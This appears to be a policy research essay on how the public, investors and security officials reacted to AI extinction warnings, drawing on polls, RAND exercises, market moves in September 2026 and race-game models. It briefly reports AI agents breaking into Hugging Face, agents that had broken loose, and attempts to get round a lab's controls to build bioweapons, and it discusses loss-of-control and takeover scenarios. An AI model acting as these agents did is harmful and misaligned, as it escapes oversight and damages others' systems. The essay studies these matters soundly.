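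Kertzer had firmer evidence about attitudes, from twelve rounds of surveys between 1975 and 2018 that put matching foreign-policy questions to 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public. He measured how closely the two groups' answers rose and fell together from question to question, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from the leaders' demographics rather than from anything they had learned in office. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 without adjusting for demographics, using a different set of questions that went beyond foreign policy.

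Leaders' and the public's answers can be highly correlated even when they differ by a constant amount. If support for every kind of military spending were 20 points higher among leaders than among the public, the correlation would be perfect.

The same idea can be tried on Pew's survey of AI experts, in which 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. Since the overall figure was 56%, about three-quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33, so sex explains only a small part of the gap. Age, education and income might explain more, but female experts were three times as likely as women in general to expect a good effect (36% to 12%), so knowing AI well or making a living from it probably matters too.

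Fund managers and generals are also mostly well-educated men, and in Pew's 2026 survey men were more likely than women to think that American leadership in AI is highly important. Some of the difference between what these audiences seem to hear and what the public hears may simply reflect demographics.

### Officials in an imagined crisis

RAND has tried to find out what officials would do when they have two hours, incomplete information and colleagues who disagree, which a survey can't show. In its series of exercises, called Day After AGI, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that each scenario is both an emergency for American security and a sign that the world is on its way to transformative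 AI. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players recommend what the government should do.

Girven, a member of the RAND team, counts 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of one scenario with 119 people, including senior government officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone has used AI to design a virus, which escapes by accident and causes a pandemic.

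TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about the AI race, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told them they had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement, so the session is evidence only of how some informed people chose to act.

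None of these exercises can show how often officials would choose to race or to hold back. The players in a session persuade one another, so 13 people who agree on a recommendation count as one observation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of another scenario. If all four groups in such a series made the same choice, it could still be chance, because groups that make that choice only half the time would all make it in one of every 16 series. The players are also people who agreed to spend an afternoon on AGI, and the designers decide what has gone wrong and how much the players know about it.

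RAND designed its exercises to find gaps in the government's plans before a real crisis exposes them, not to measure opinion. The Canadian government had a similar aim when its Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, helped run a full-day exercise in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report, calls its findings preliminary.

Organisers of exercises could learn more about how people hear warnings by varying one fact at random. Half the groups might be told that an AI had attacked the power grid on its own, and the other half that Chinese officers had ordered it to. If both halves recommended the same retaliation and the same rush to build better AI, the players would be responding to a loss of control as they would to an enemy attack. Organisers could also run the scenario with randomly chosen citizens to see whether experience in government changes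 what players recommend.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers randomly assigned investors or serving security officials to see a catastrophe warning and compared their reactions with the public's. Such an experiment looks feasible, because others have recruited similar people for studies on other subjects. Peez, a political scientist, ran a paired experiment about Russia's invasion of Ukraine that included 253 staff members of the US executive branch. *Public and expert preferences in survey experiments in foreign policy* reports parallel experiments on foreign-policy experts and the public. Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and ordinary citizens, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power when they had the chance.

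An experiment testing whether the public hears both danger and opportunity in a warning could also include fund managers, security officials and legislators' staff. Each person would read one of three articles, chosen at random. The first would be neutral news about AI. The second would say that AGI will be extremely powerful and could be catastrophic, without explaining how. The third would make the same claim and explain why an AI might turn on whoever builds it. Everyone would then answer the same questions about catastrophe, regulation and China, and make the same small investment choice with real money.

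If the second article made officials more eager to race and the third did not, Karnofsky would be right that a warning about power alone backfires. If both articles had that effect on officials and neither had it on the public, the difference would come from the audience, not from a badly explained message. If fund managers put more money into AI after reading a warning and members of the public did not, investors would be more likely than the public to see a warning as an opportunity. Researchers would also need to check that participants had taken in the article, as Guntermann and Lenz recommend, because otherwise a finding of no difference could mean that nobody was paying attention.

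The main obstacle is finding enough officials. Suppose 253 officials and 2,000 citizens each read one of two articles, then answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion starts out evenly divided. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the article's effect on officials and its effect on citizens only if the gap was at least about 19 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point gap with the same probability would take about 1,600 officials and 1,600 citizens. Finer answer scales, or asking the same questions before and after people read, would reduce the number of people needed.

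Some officials might give their government's position instead of their own, even in an anonymous survey. Many fund managers and officials have also heard the warnings repeatedly since 2023, so another article might have little effect on them even if the first warning they heard changed their minds.

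## One set of warnings heard by everyone: September 2026

Events in September 2026 were a rough substitute for the missing experiment on citizens, fund managers and officials. Within two weeks, all three audiences heard people inside the leading laboratories say that AI could kill everyone. Pollsters, stock exchanges and reporters recorded the responses at nearly the same time, so differences between the audiences are less likely to come from hearing different speakers in different years. But no comparable group missed the warnings, and much else happened in the same weeks.

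### Five days of warnings

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and most computation-heavy stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Thursday his post had more than 150 million views, including repeat views.

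Coxon expected people to suspect a marketing stunt and denied it was one. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his stake in Anthropic would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within a day that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His number was not unusual, since Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated 10% to 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. But many people were hearing such a figure for the first time, and from someone whose job was to prevent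 the disaster. Others called the post a blunder, or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

More insiders followed. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die. On Friday Joe Benton, another alignment researcher, said he had left Anthropic two weeks earlier because companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human.

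On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that Elon Musk answered "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman also voiced support. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too. Between Tuesday and Saturday, the news had gone from a little-known researcher who thought AI could kill everyone to the heads of four rival laboratories who wanted to slow down.

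### Three polls in eight days

Three pollsters questioned Americans between 13 and 20 September. All three began after Amodei's essay appeared, so their results can't separate the public's response to the talk of extinction from its response to the proposed slowdown.

| Poll | Dates | Adults | Margin of error | Answer on slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | ±2.2 points | 48% pause, 31% continue |
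| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | ±2.5 points | Slow AI down, but do not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | ±3 points | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |

Politico's poll had the most direct question about the warning itself. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 17% were far more pessimistic than Hubinger. But "moderate" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. The 63% total therefore shows how many people take the danger seriously, as does Quinnipiac's 73% later that month.

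In the same poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

Politico's question about a pause was less neutral. Respondents could say either that AI is already "good enough" and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Someone content with today's chatbots could choose the pause without fearing extinction. Reuters/Ipsos asked more simply whether slowing development would be a good or a bad thing. Few respondents opposed a slowdown, but The Straits Times reports that about a third were unsure or gave no answer.

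The CBS News poll suggests that the public hears more than danger. Most Americans wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, so some people must hold both views. The United States could slow down and stay ahead if China also slowed down, or if the American lead was large enough. Amodei's proposal of a global slowdown would suit people who want both. When a Reuters/Ipsos poll made people choose that same week, most put safe development above staying ahead.

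It is harder to show that the warnings changed anyone's mind. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so most people had heard at least part of the message. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March, but a three-point rise could be chance. Much of the fear also predates these warnings. In May 2023, before the extinction statement, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Politico's total three years later was almost the same, though its question was different.

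YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. These two readings don't show how much of the rise among liberals came in September. The rise may also be partly due to liberals' dislike of a president who champions AI.

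The gap between the parties depended on what the pollster asked. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The Blaze adds that 17% of each group thought that outcome almost certain. The gap was wider in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". But answers to a general question about AI's risks also reflect worries that divide the parties more than extinction does, such as AI's effect on the environment. About two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about that effect in an Associated Press poll cited by Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

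### Trading on Monday 14 September

Investors had their first chance to trade on Amodei's essay the following Monday. Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the day's moves:

| Shares | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +14% |
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | +2% or more |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.3% |
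| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq composite | −0.6% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index (chip makers) | −5.9% |
| Corning, Teradyne and Coherent (AI hardware) | −12% or worse |

Investors moved money from some AI companies to others. If they had suddenly come to expect extinction, they would have had reason to pay less for every company. Chip makers depend on new orders, which a slowdown would reduce. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta buy the chips, so they could spend less and still earn large profits from their existing businesses. Software shares had fallen that year because investors feared AI would make the companies' products obsolete. They were among the day's best performers, perhaps because a slowdown would give the companies more time to adapt. Cybersecurity firms gained from a danger that customers can pay them to reduce.

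The timing also suggests that investors were responding to the slowdown. Coxon and Hubinger made their claims before the market opened on Wednesday, so investors had three full days to trade on them that week. They did not learn until the weekend that the heads of the laboratories wanted to slow down.

By a rough calculation, the 0.5% fall in the S&P 500 could represent only a small rise in fear of extinction. A 10% chance of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year. In the earlier example of a $100 share with a $4 dividend, an investor who came to believe in a new risk of that size would pay only about $80. If fear of extinction had caused the whole fall in the index, investors would have raised their estimate of the risk by only about 0.02 percentage points a year, or one in 5,000. This measures only a change in belief, so it can't show what investors already feared the week before,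 or whether they also raised their estimate of what AI would earn.

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5% that Monday, a level it had rarely reached since 2007. Theory also predicts that fear of extinction would push up interest rates, but two other causes are much more likely. Oil cost about $106 a barrel because of the conflict in the Middle East, and traders saw a better than 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on Wednesday.

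Even the fall in chip shares may overstate how seriously investors took the slowdown. The semiconductor index was still up 84% over the year, and Art Hogan, a strategist at B. Riley Wealth, said that anyone looking for a reason to take profits had got a good one. Giuseppe Sette, co-founder of an investment analytics firm, called any fall in AI shares "simply a buying opportunity". He was optimistic because he expected China to prevent any major slowdown, rather than because he took the warning as a sign of AI's value.

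### Washington's replies

President Trump rejected the warnings several times within a week. He told one reporter "It's going to be fine" because "we'll always have something to stop them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*. When another reporter asked on Thursday 10 September whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said he had none, and that his concern was what would happen if America did not win in AI. On Monday he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. That afternoon he telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and Trump told the audience that the idea of AI taking over was "all a hoax".

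Trump denied that AI was dangerous and used China as a reason not to slow down. He did not argue that AI was so dangerous that America had to have it first. He did seem to accept that AI would be powerful, since he thought losing would put the country in a very bad position, but he had called AI a race long before September. His replies are good evidence that the warnings failed to persuade him, but they do little to show that the warnings made him keener to race.

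The Pentagon's reply was similar. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defence conference on the same Thursday that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he grouped the fear of extinction with fears about unemployment, data centres and change in general, and thought the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harm. But Michael also had reasons unrelated to AGI to discount a warning from Anthropic's staff. He had helped lead failed negotiations with the company over the safeguards it wanted on military use of its AI. The Pentagon had since declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging that decision in court.

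Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also spoke in Washington that day, and in public he treated the danger as misuse by an enemy. He said that handling AI responsibly meant keeping it away from adversaries who would harm the country. Sanger and Volz note that he did not directly address the pace of development or the agents that had broken loose.

His office may have been more worried than he sounded. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the cyber director's office were the most concerned of the president's advisers about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster than people can control. The source also said that "most of the administration is accelerationist". This evidence is thin because it comes from one unnamed person in an industry that was then working with legislators on regulation.

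Some evidence supports the idea that officials kept their worries to themselves. Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said that technology executives had called Trump to complain about potential policies, which the government then changed or dropped. Garcia had left before the September warnings, so he was describing the administration's habits rather than its reaction to Coxon.

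Officials had already acted on a narrower danger. Early in the summer, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed an extraordinary ability to hack secure systems, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary 30-day safety review of new models. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said Mythos had "spooked the federal government" over cyberattacks and national security more broadly.

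Low probability alone does not explain why forecasts of extinction had less effect. Sanger and Volz recall Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which required the government to act on even a remote chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Hubinger's estimate was more than ten times as high. Officials may have disbelieved it, or they may find it easier to act on a small chance when there is an enemy to act against.

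### What arrived along with the warnings

Few people heard the warnings in isolation from other AI news. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon mentioned the attack in his thread, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. In the week of his resignation, Anthropic announced that unidentified people had tried to get around its controls to build biological weapons, and that Iran had tried to use its models to target American navy ships. A voter alarmed by AI in mid-September could have been thinking of any of these events. Officials who worried mainly about adversaries also had new evidence for their view.

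The call for a slowdown is harder to set aside, because it affected each audience differently. It gave the public a remedy that they could support to protect their jobs. Investors took it as a forecast of fewer chip orders, and the administration took it as a demand to give up part of a lead over China. Coxon had combined the extinction warning with a call for a slowdown from the start, proposing that laboratories agree on the pace of development and perhaps temporarily ban making models more capable. If he and Amodei had warned of extinction without asking for anything, chip shares might not have fallen and Trump might not have needed to mention China.

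Xi Jinping was due in Washington on 24 September, and AI was expected to be high on the agenda. Trump was about to negotiate with China, so he had reason not to suggest that America might slow down first. The visit could also have been a chance to propose that both countries slow down, but when Trump mentioned the visit in his answer about extinction, he talked about the state dinner.

The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and both parties were already arguing about data centres. On 15 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a forum in Washington on the dangers of AI and the power of the billionaires who own it. Some respondents' answers to pollsters may have reflected their opinions of those billionaires or of the president.

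### Where the audiences really differed

The public, investors and security officials heard much the same warnings but were responding to different questions. Investors' reactions don't contradict the public's, because share prices mostly reflected how investors expected a slowdown to affect profits, while pollsters asked people whether AI might destroy humanity and whether its development should slow down.

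Trump and the public can be compared more directly, because a reporter asked him about extinction in plain words. He said he had no concerns, while 60% of the people who had voted for him saw at least a moderate risk. Differences in how their views were measured can't explain a disagreement that large. His voters were closely divided about what to do, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Trump is only one official, though, and the reported worries of Bessent and the cyber director's office suggest that others in his administration were closer to the public.

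Little in these two weeks suggests that the warnings made people hurry to develop AI. Investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI build-out, and the officials who wanted development to continue said the danger was exaggerated. This doesn't rule out a slower effect. An official who dismisses the risk of extinction in September could still ask for a larger AI budget in the spring.

The audiences were also responding to one another. Trump had made clear by midmorning on 14 September that he opposed a slowdown, so that day's closing prices reflect his reply as well as Amodei's essay. Sette expected no major slowdown because of the race with China, which was also Trump's reason for refusing one. Some investors who seemed unmoved by the warnings may have been judging the government's likely response rather than the danger.

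## What could explain the difference

Several explanations of the apparent split could be true at once, and some apply to only one audience. The best way to tell them apart is to compare their predictions about, for example, whether a frightened person would still buy AI shares, or whether two officials who fear AI equally would agree about China.

### A shareholder and a voter

The audiences may respond differently mainly because they face different decisions. Poll respondents judge what society should do about AI, and society's choice could change the danger. An investor buying a few shares can hardly affect it, so she only has to decide what to own while the danger lasts.

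Suppose a risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average result, faces a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, whatever she buys. If humanity survives, each dollar she puts into bonds will be worth $1.40, while each dollar in AI shares will be worth $3 if AI succeeds commercially and $0.50 if it disappoints. If those two outcomes are equally likely, each dollar in shares will be worth $1.75 on average.

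| Value of each dollar invested | If humanity survives | Allowing for a 10% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $1.75 | $1.575 |
| Bonds | $1.40 | $1.26 |

The shares beat the bonds by 25% in both columns, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. An investor who fully believes the warning and one who dismisses it should therefore make the same purchase.

Now suppose she can vote on whether AI development goes ahead. Stopping it would remove the danger and leave her with $1.40 for each dollar of savings. Going ahead would carry a 10% risk of extinction and leave her with $1.75 on average if she survives. If she cared only about money, she would vote to go ahead, because 90% of $1.75 is $1.575, which is more than $1.40. If she also values staying alive at ten times her savings, stopping is worth 11.4 times her savings and going ahead only 10.575 times (90% of 11.75), so she would vote to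 stop. The value she puts on her life doesn't affect what she buys, because she is equally likely to die whether she owns shares or bonds. She could therefore vote for a halt and buy AI shares without contradicting herself.

The columnist in The Business Times who called buying Anthropic's shares "both perverse and sensible" also suggested that AI's biggest believers and its most fearful investors may be the same people. Trading on 14 September 2026 fits this explanation, because investors seemed to react to how a slowdown would affect profits if the world survives. There is no survey that measures both fear of AI and investment in it among the same people.

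The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* argues that shares could become worthless if AI goes extremely well, just as they would after extinction. Many of Anthropic's staff think AI could go so well that money hardly matters, and Amodei wrote in 2024 that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense" at that point. Bonds would be worthless too, but shares would lose more, because they would have paid $3 if AI succeeded. In the example, shares remain the better purchase only if money keeps its value in more than about 56% of the futures in which AI succeeds. A buyer therefore has to expect AI to change the economy a great deal without making money pointless.

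Another difficulty is that one vote or poll answer changes the danger no more than one share purchase does. Voters and poll respondents differ from investors instead in what they are asked to consider. A voter who says AI should slow down is describing what she wants everyone to do, and her private choices may look much more like an investor's. Many people who think AI is bad for society still find it useful in their own lives.

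Investors as a group affect the danger, since their money pays for chips and researchers. But each can reason that someone else would have bought the shares, and small buyers of Anthropic's stock had little say in how the company would behave. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the shares on offer were only about 6% of the company. Anthropic's trust fills four of the seven board seats, and even if the founders' special share lapsed, ordinary shareholders would need 85% of their class of shares to take those seats back. Lenders, by contrast, can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes. The explanation therefore fits someone saving for a pension better than a large backer who could have asked for safety terms.

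### Two countries in a race

Officials' decisions can change the danger, but so can a rival's. Two states that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950 and Robert Jervis analysed it in 1978.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the argument for racing by scoring each outcome. If neither country races to AGI, each gets 3. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2. Subtracting 2 from both countries' scores whenever either races would show the effect of fearing a shared danger, that AI might escape everyone's control.

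| What the countries do | Without the shared danger | With the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| Only A races | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B −2 |
| Only B races | A 0, B 4 | A −2, B 2 |
| Both race | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

Without the shared danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the shared danger, each country does better by doing what the other does. If the other holds back, it gets 3 by holding back rather than 2 by racing. If the other races, it gets 0 by racing rather than −2 by holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and think it describes the race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

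The more a country fears losing control, the less trust it needs to hold back. With these scores, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the shared danger subtracted 5 points instead of 2, a likelihood of just over one-third would be enough. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that states can tolerate less reliable inspections when a race would be worse.

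Other models differ on whether fear is enough to stop a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that mutual restraint can become stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. In the table, racing alone earns one extra point, so any shared danger greater than one point is enough. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a game in which both sides sabotage each other, and finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

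Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that these results hold only before a race begins. If B is already racing, A loses the same amount from the shared danger whether or not it joins, so the danger cancels out of A's decision. A gains 2 points by racing, however severe the danger is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors race even though they expect to end up worse off, and concludes that this region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse. He also expects a smaller AI disaster to have little effect, because the prize for winning would remain.

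Tan's cancellation works only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose instead that competition makes both countries careless, so each loses 2 points if one races and 5 if both do. If its rival races, A would then get −3 by racing and −2 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the prize is so large, since a rival could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race.

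*The Manhattan Trap* describes a hypothetical official who believes the warning and races anyway. She sees a 10% chance that America would lose control of a superintelligence it built. If America doesn't build one, she sees a 20% chance that China will, and she thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as losing control, so she builds it. If a Chinese superintelligence were certain to lead to Chinese dominance, and she thought extinction from losing control would be more than twice as bad, she would hold back.

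*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the AGI race remains a prisoner's dilemma because governments care more about their lead over a rival than about safety. According to the paper, defeat seems immediate, while loss of control lies in the future. In its model, each country cuts safety to the minimum.

If the rivalry explanation is right, officials will focus more on what China does than on how dangerous AI is. The best experimental support comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of participants played a game of at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved her forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved her one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised her chance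 of a setback if she won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players behaved about as unsafely with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the researchers included. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance. The game doesn't test Tan's argument, because the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a loss of control would hurt both countries.

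Outside the laboratory, rivalry is consistent with Vance's answer to the New York Times and Johnson's objection to a moratorium, since both men said that China might not stop. It is also consistent with the worry among the conservative men in the Engagious focus groups that China would ignore American rules, though they mostly supported a binding agreement. Rivalry does not explain Trump's position in September, because he denied there was any danger. It also does not depend on warnings of catastrophe, since American officials were already talking about a race before 2023.

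The public and security officials may hear these warnings differently because they start from different questions. In the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher says that many students, once they grasp the argument about extinction, first ask why anyone is still building AI. The usual reply is that somebody else will build it anyway. The students are thinking about what humanity should do, while an official is thinking about what one country should do when another may not follow.

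### Optimists set the price

A poll counts everyone, but the price of a share depends mainly on the people who most want to own it. Suppose 100 investors are each considering buying one share in an AI company, and only ten shares are for sale. The price will settle near what the tenth-keenest investor is willing to pay. If the other 90 decide the company is worthless, the price need not move. The economist Edward Miller made this argument about shares in general in 1977. Sceptics can bet against a company by selling borrowed shares, but borrowing them can be expensive or impossible, particularly soon after a company lists.

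Anthropic's IPO had some of these features. Only a small part of the company was for sale, and The Business Times thought this scarcity was supporting the price in place of investors' conviction. The theory also predicts that the price will fall as more shares reach the market, because less enthusiastic people have to hold them. Anthropic's shares did fall, and holders could sell up to 316 million of them on the first day. But the whole AI sector was falling too, so this is weak evidence.

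The theory has a larger gap in explaining how investors hear warnings, because people who buy AI shares out of optimism about profits may still be pessimistic about survival. Thousands of Anthropic employees own its shares and take the danger seriously, though they received many of those shares as pay rather than choosing them as an outside investor would. Index funds also bought shares automatically, whatever their managers thought about AI. To test the theory, researchers would have to check whether people who choose to buy AI shares fear catastrophe less than people with similar savings who don't.

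### Dread

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues found in the 1970s that ordinary people and experts mean different things by "risk". In *Rating the Risks*, they asked students, members of the League of Women Voters and of another local club, and professional risk experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from handguns to food colouring. The experts' ratings closely followed how many people each one killed in a year, while the other groups' ratings did so only loosely.

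Slovic and his colleagues then asked about nine qualities of each danger, such as whether people faced it voluntarily, understood it and could control it. The researchers could predict the students' and League members' ratings almost perfectly from how much people dreaded the danger, how likely an accident was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' ratings.

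Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. Students and League members ranked it the riskiest of the 30. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous for nuclear power. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident, an extremely unlikely one, would cause 3,300 immediate deaths.

AGI has most of the same qualities. It is unfamiliar, people did not choose to face it, and those who warn about it say it may be impossible to control and could kill everyone. It will therefore worry people who judge danger by dread much more than people who judge it by past deaths. People can strongly dread an event they think unlikely, which would explain why 73% of Americans could be concerned about a threat to human survival when far fewer expected extinction.

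Other findings don't fit this explanation. If dread made the public exaggerate the danger, ordinary people should have given a major AI disaster a higher probability than experts did, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey they gave it a much lower one. Dread should also make people act, but voters ranked AI well below the economy, and Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about extinction were the least compelling.

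Risk researchers have also found that people who see more benefit in a technology, such as nuclear power or genetically modified food, tend to see less risk in it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this as a consistent pattern. It could help explain the reaction of investors, whose job is to look for benefits and who might therefore overlook dangers. But the institute's experts expected both more benefit and more risk of disaster than the public did, so the pattern may not hold for people who know AI well. No comparable survey shows whether it holds for fund managers.

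### The habit of looking for an enemy

Security officials spend their careers judging what adversaries can do and intend to do. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would not be hostile in the usual way, nor would it be acting for a foreign government. Officials may therefore interpret a warning about losing control of the technology as a warning that an adversary will get it first, which is a threat they know how to handle.

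If so, they should respond strongly to AI dangers that involve an adversary and weakly to those that don't. The Trump administration acted after seeing what Mythos could do for hackers, but dismissed forecasts of extinction. Cairncross, the cyber director, talked about keeping AI away from adversaries. These examples fit, but Cairncross's job is to stop adversaries, so his remarks may reflect his duties rather than how he sees the danger.

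There are also many exceptions. The British institute kept studying loss of control after ministers renamed it, and Mitre included loss of control in his list for the Senate. Kertzer's comparison of experiments is another reason for caution, because elites and citizens usually responded similarly to the same information. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal.

### A different message for each audience

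The audiences may also hear different things because speakers tell them different things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that companies used the language of national security when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in 2025, and argues that this language makes regulation look like a threat to national survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted material. Anthropic's prospectus described catastrophe to investors as a risk to the business.

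News organisations may widen these differences by choosing what to report. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that a risk experts consider minor can cause great public concern because people's responses depend on psychology, culture and social life as well as on the hazard. A newspaper can make a warning sound like a call to race by leading its coverage of a Senate hearing with "wonder weapons", or like a forecast of profits by focusing on chip shares when it covers a slowdown.

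Good evidence shows that speakers adapt their messages, but little evidence shows that this caused the split. Companies may talk to officials about China because officials already care about China. Events in September 2026 also count against the explanation, because Trump and the people who voted for him heard the same claim about extinction and responded very differently. Investors also heard the warning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* reports that Anthropic told them the probability of existential risk would rise as its systems took over more AI research than humans could evaluate.

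### Trust in whoever would control AGI

People may be more willing to see AGI built if they trust whoever would own it. A defence official can imagine his own government in charge, and a large investor can imagine a company he partly owns. Most citizens would be under the power of people they didn't choose. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the small group controlling it power over every American institution, and would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A citizen who agrees would still see that danger if America won the race.

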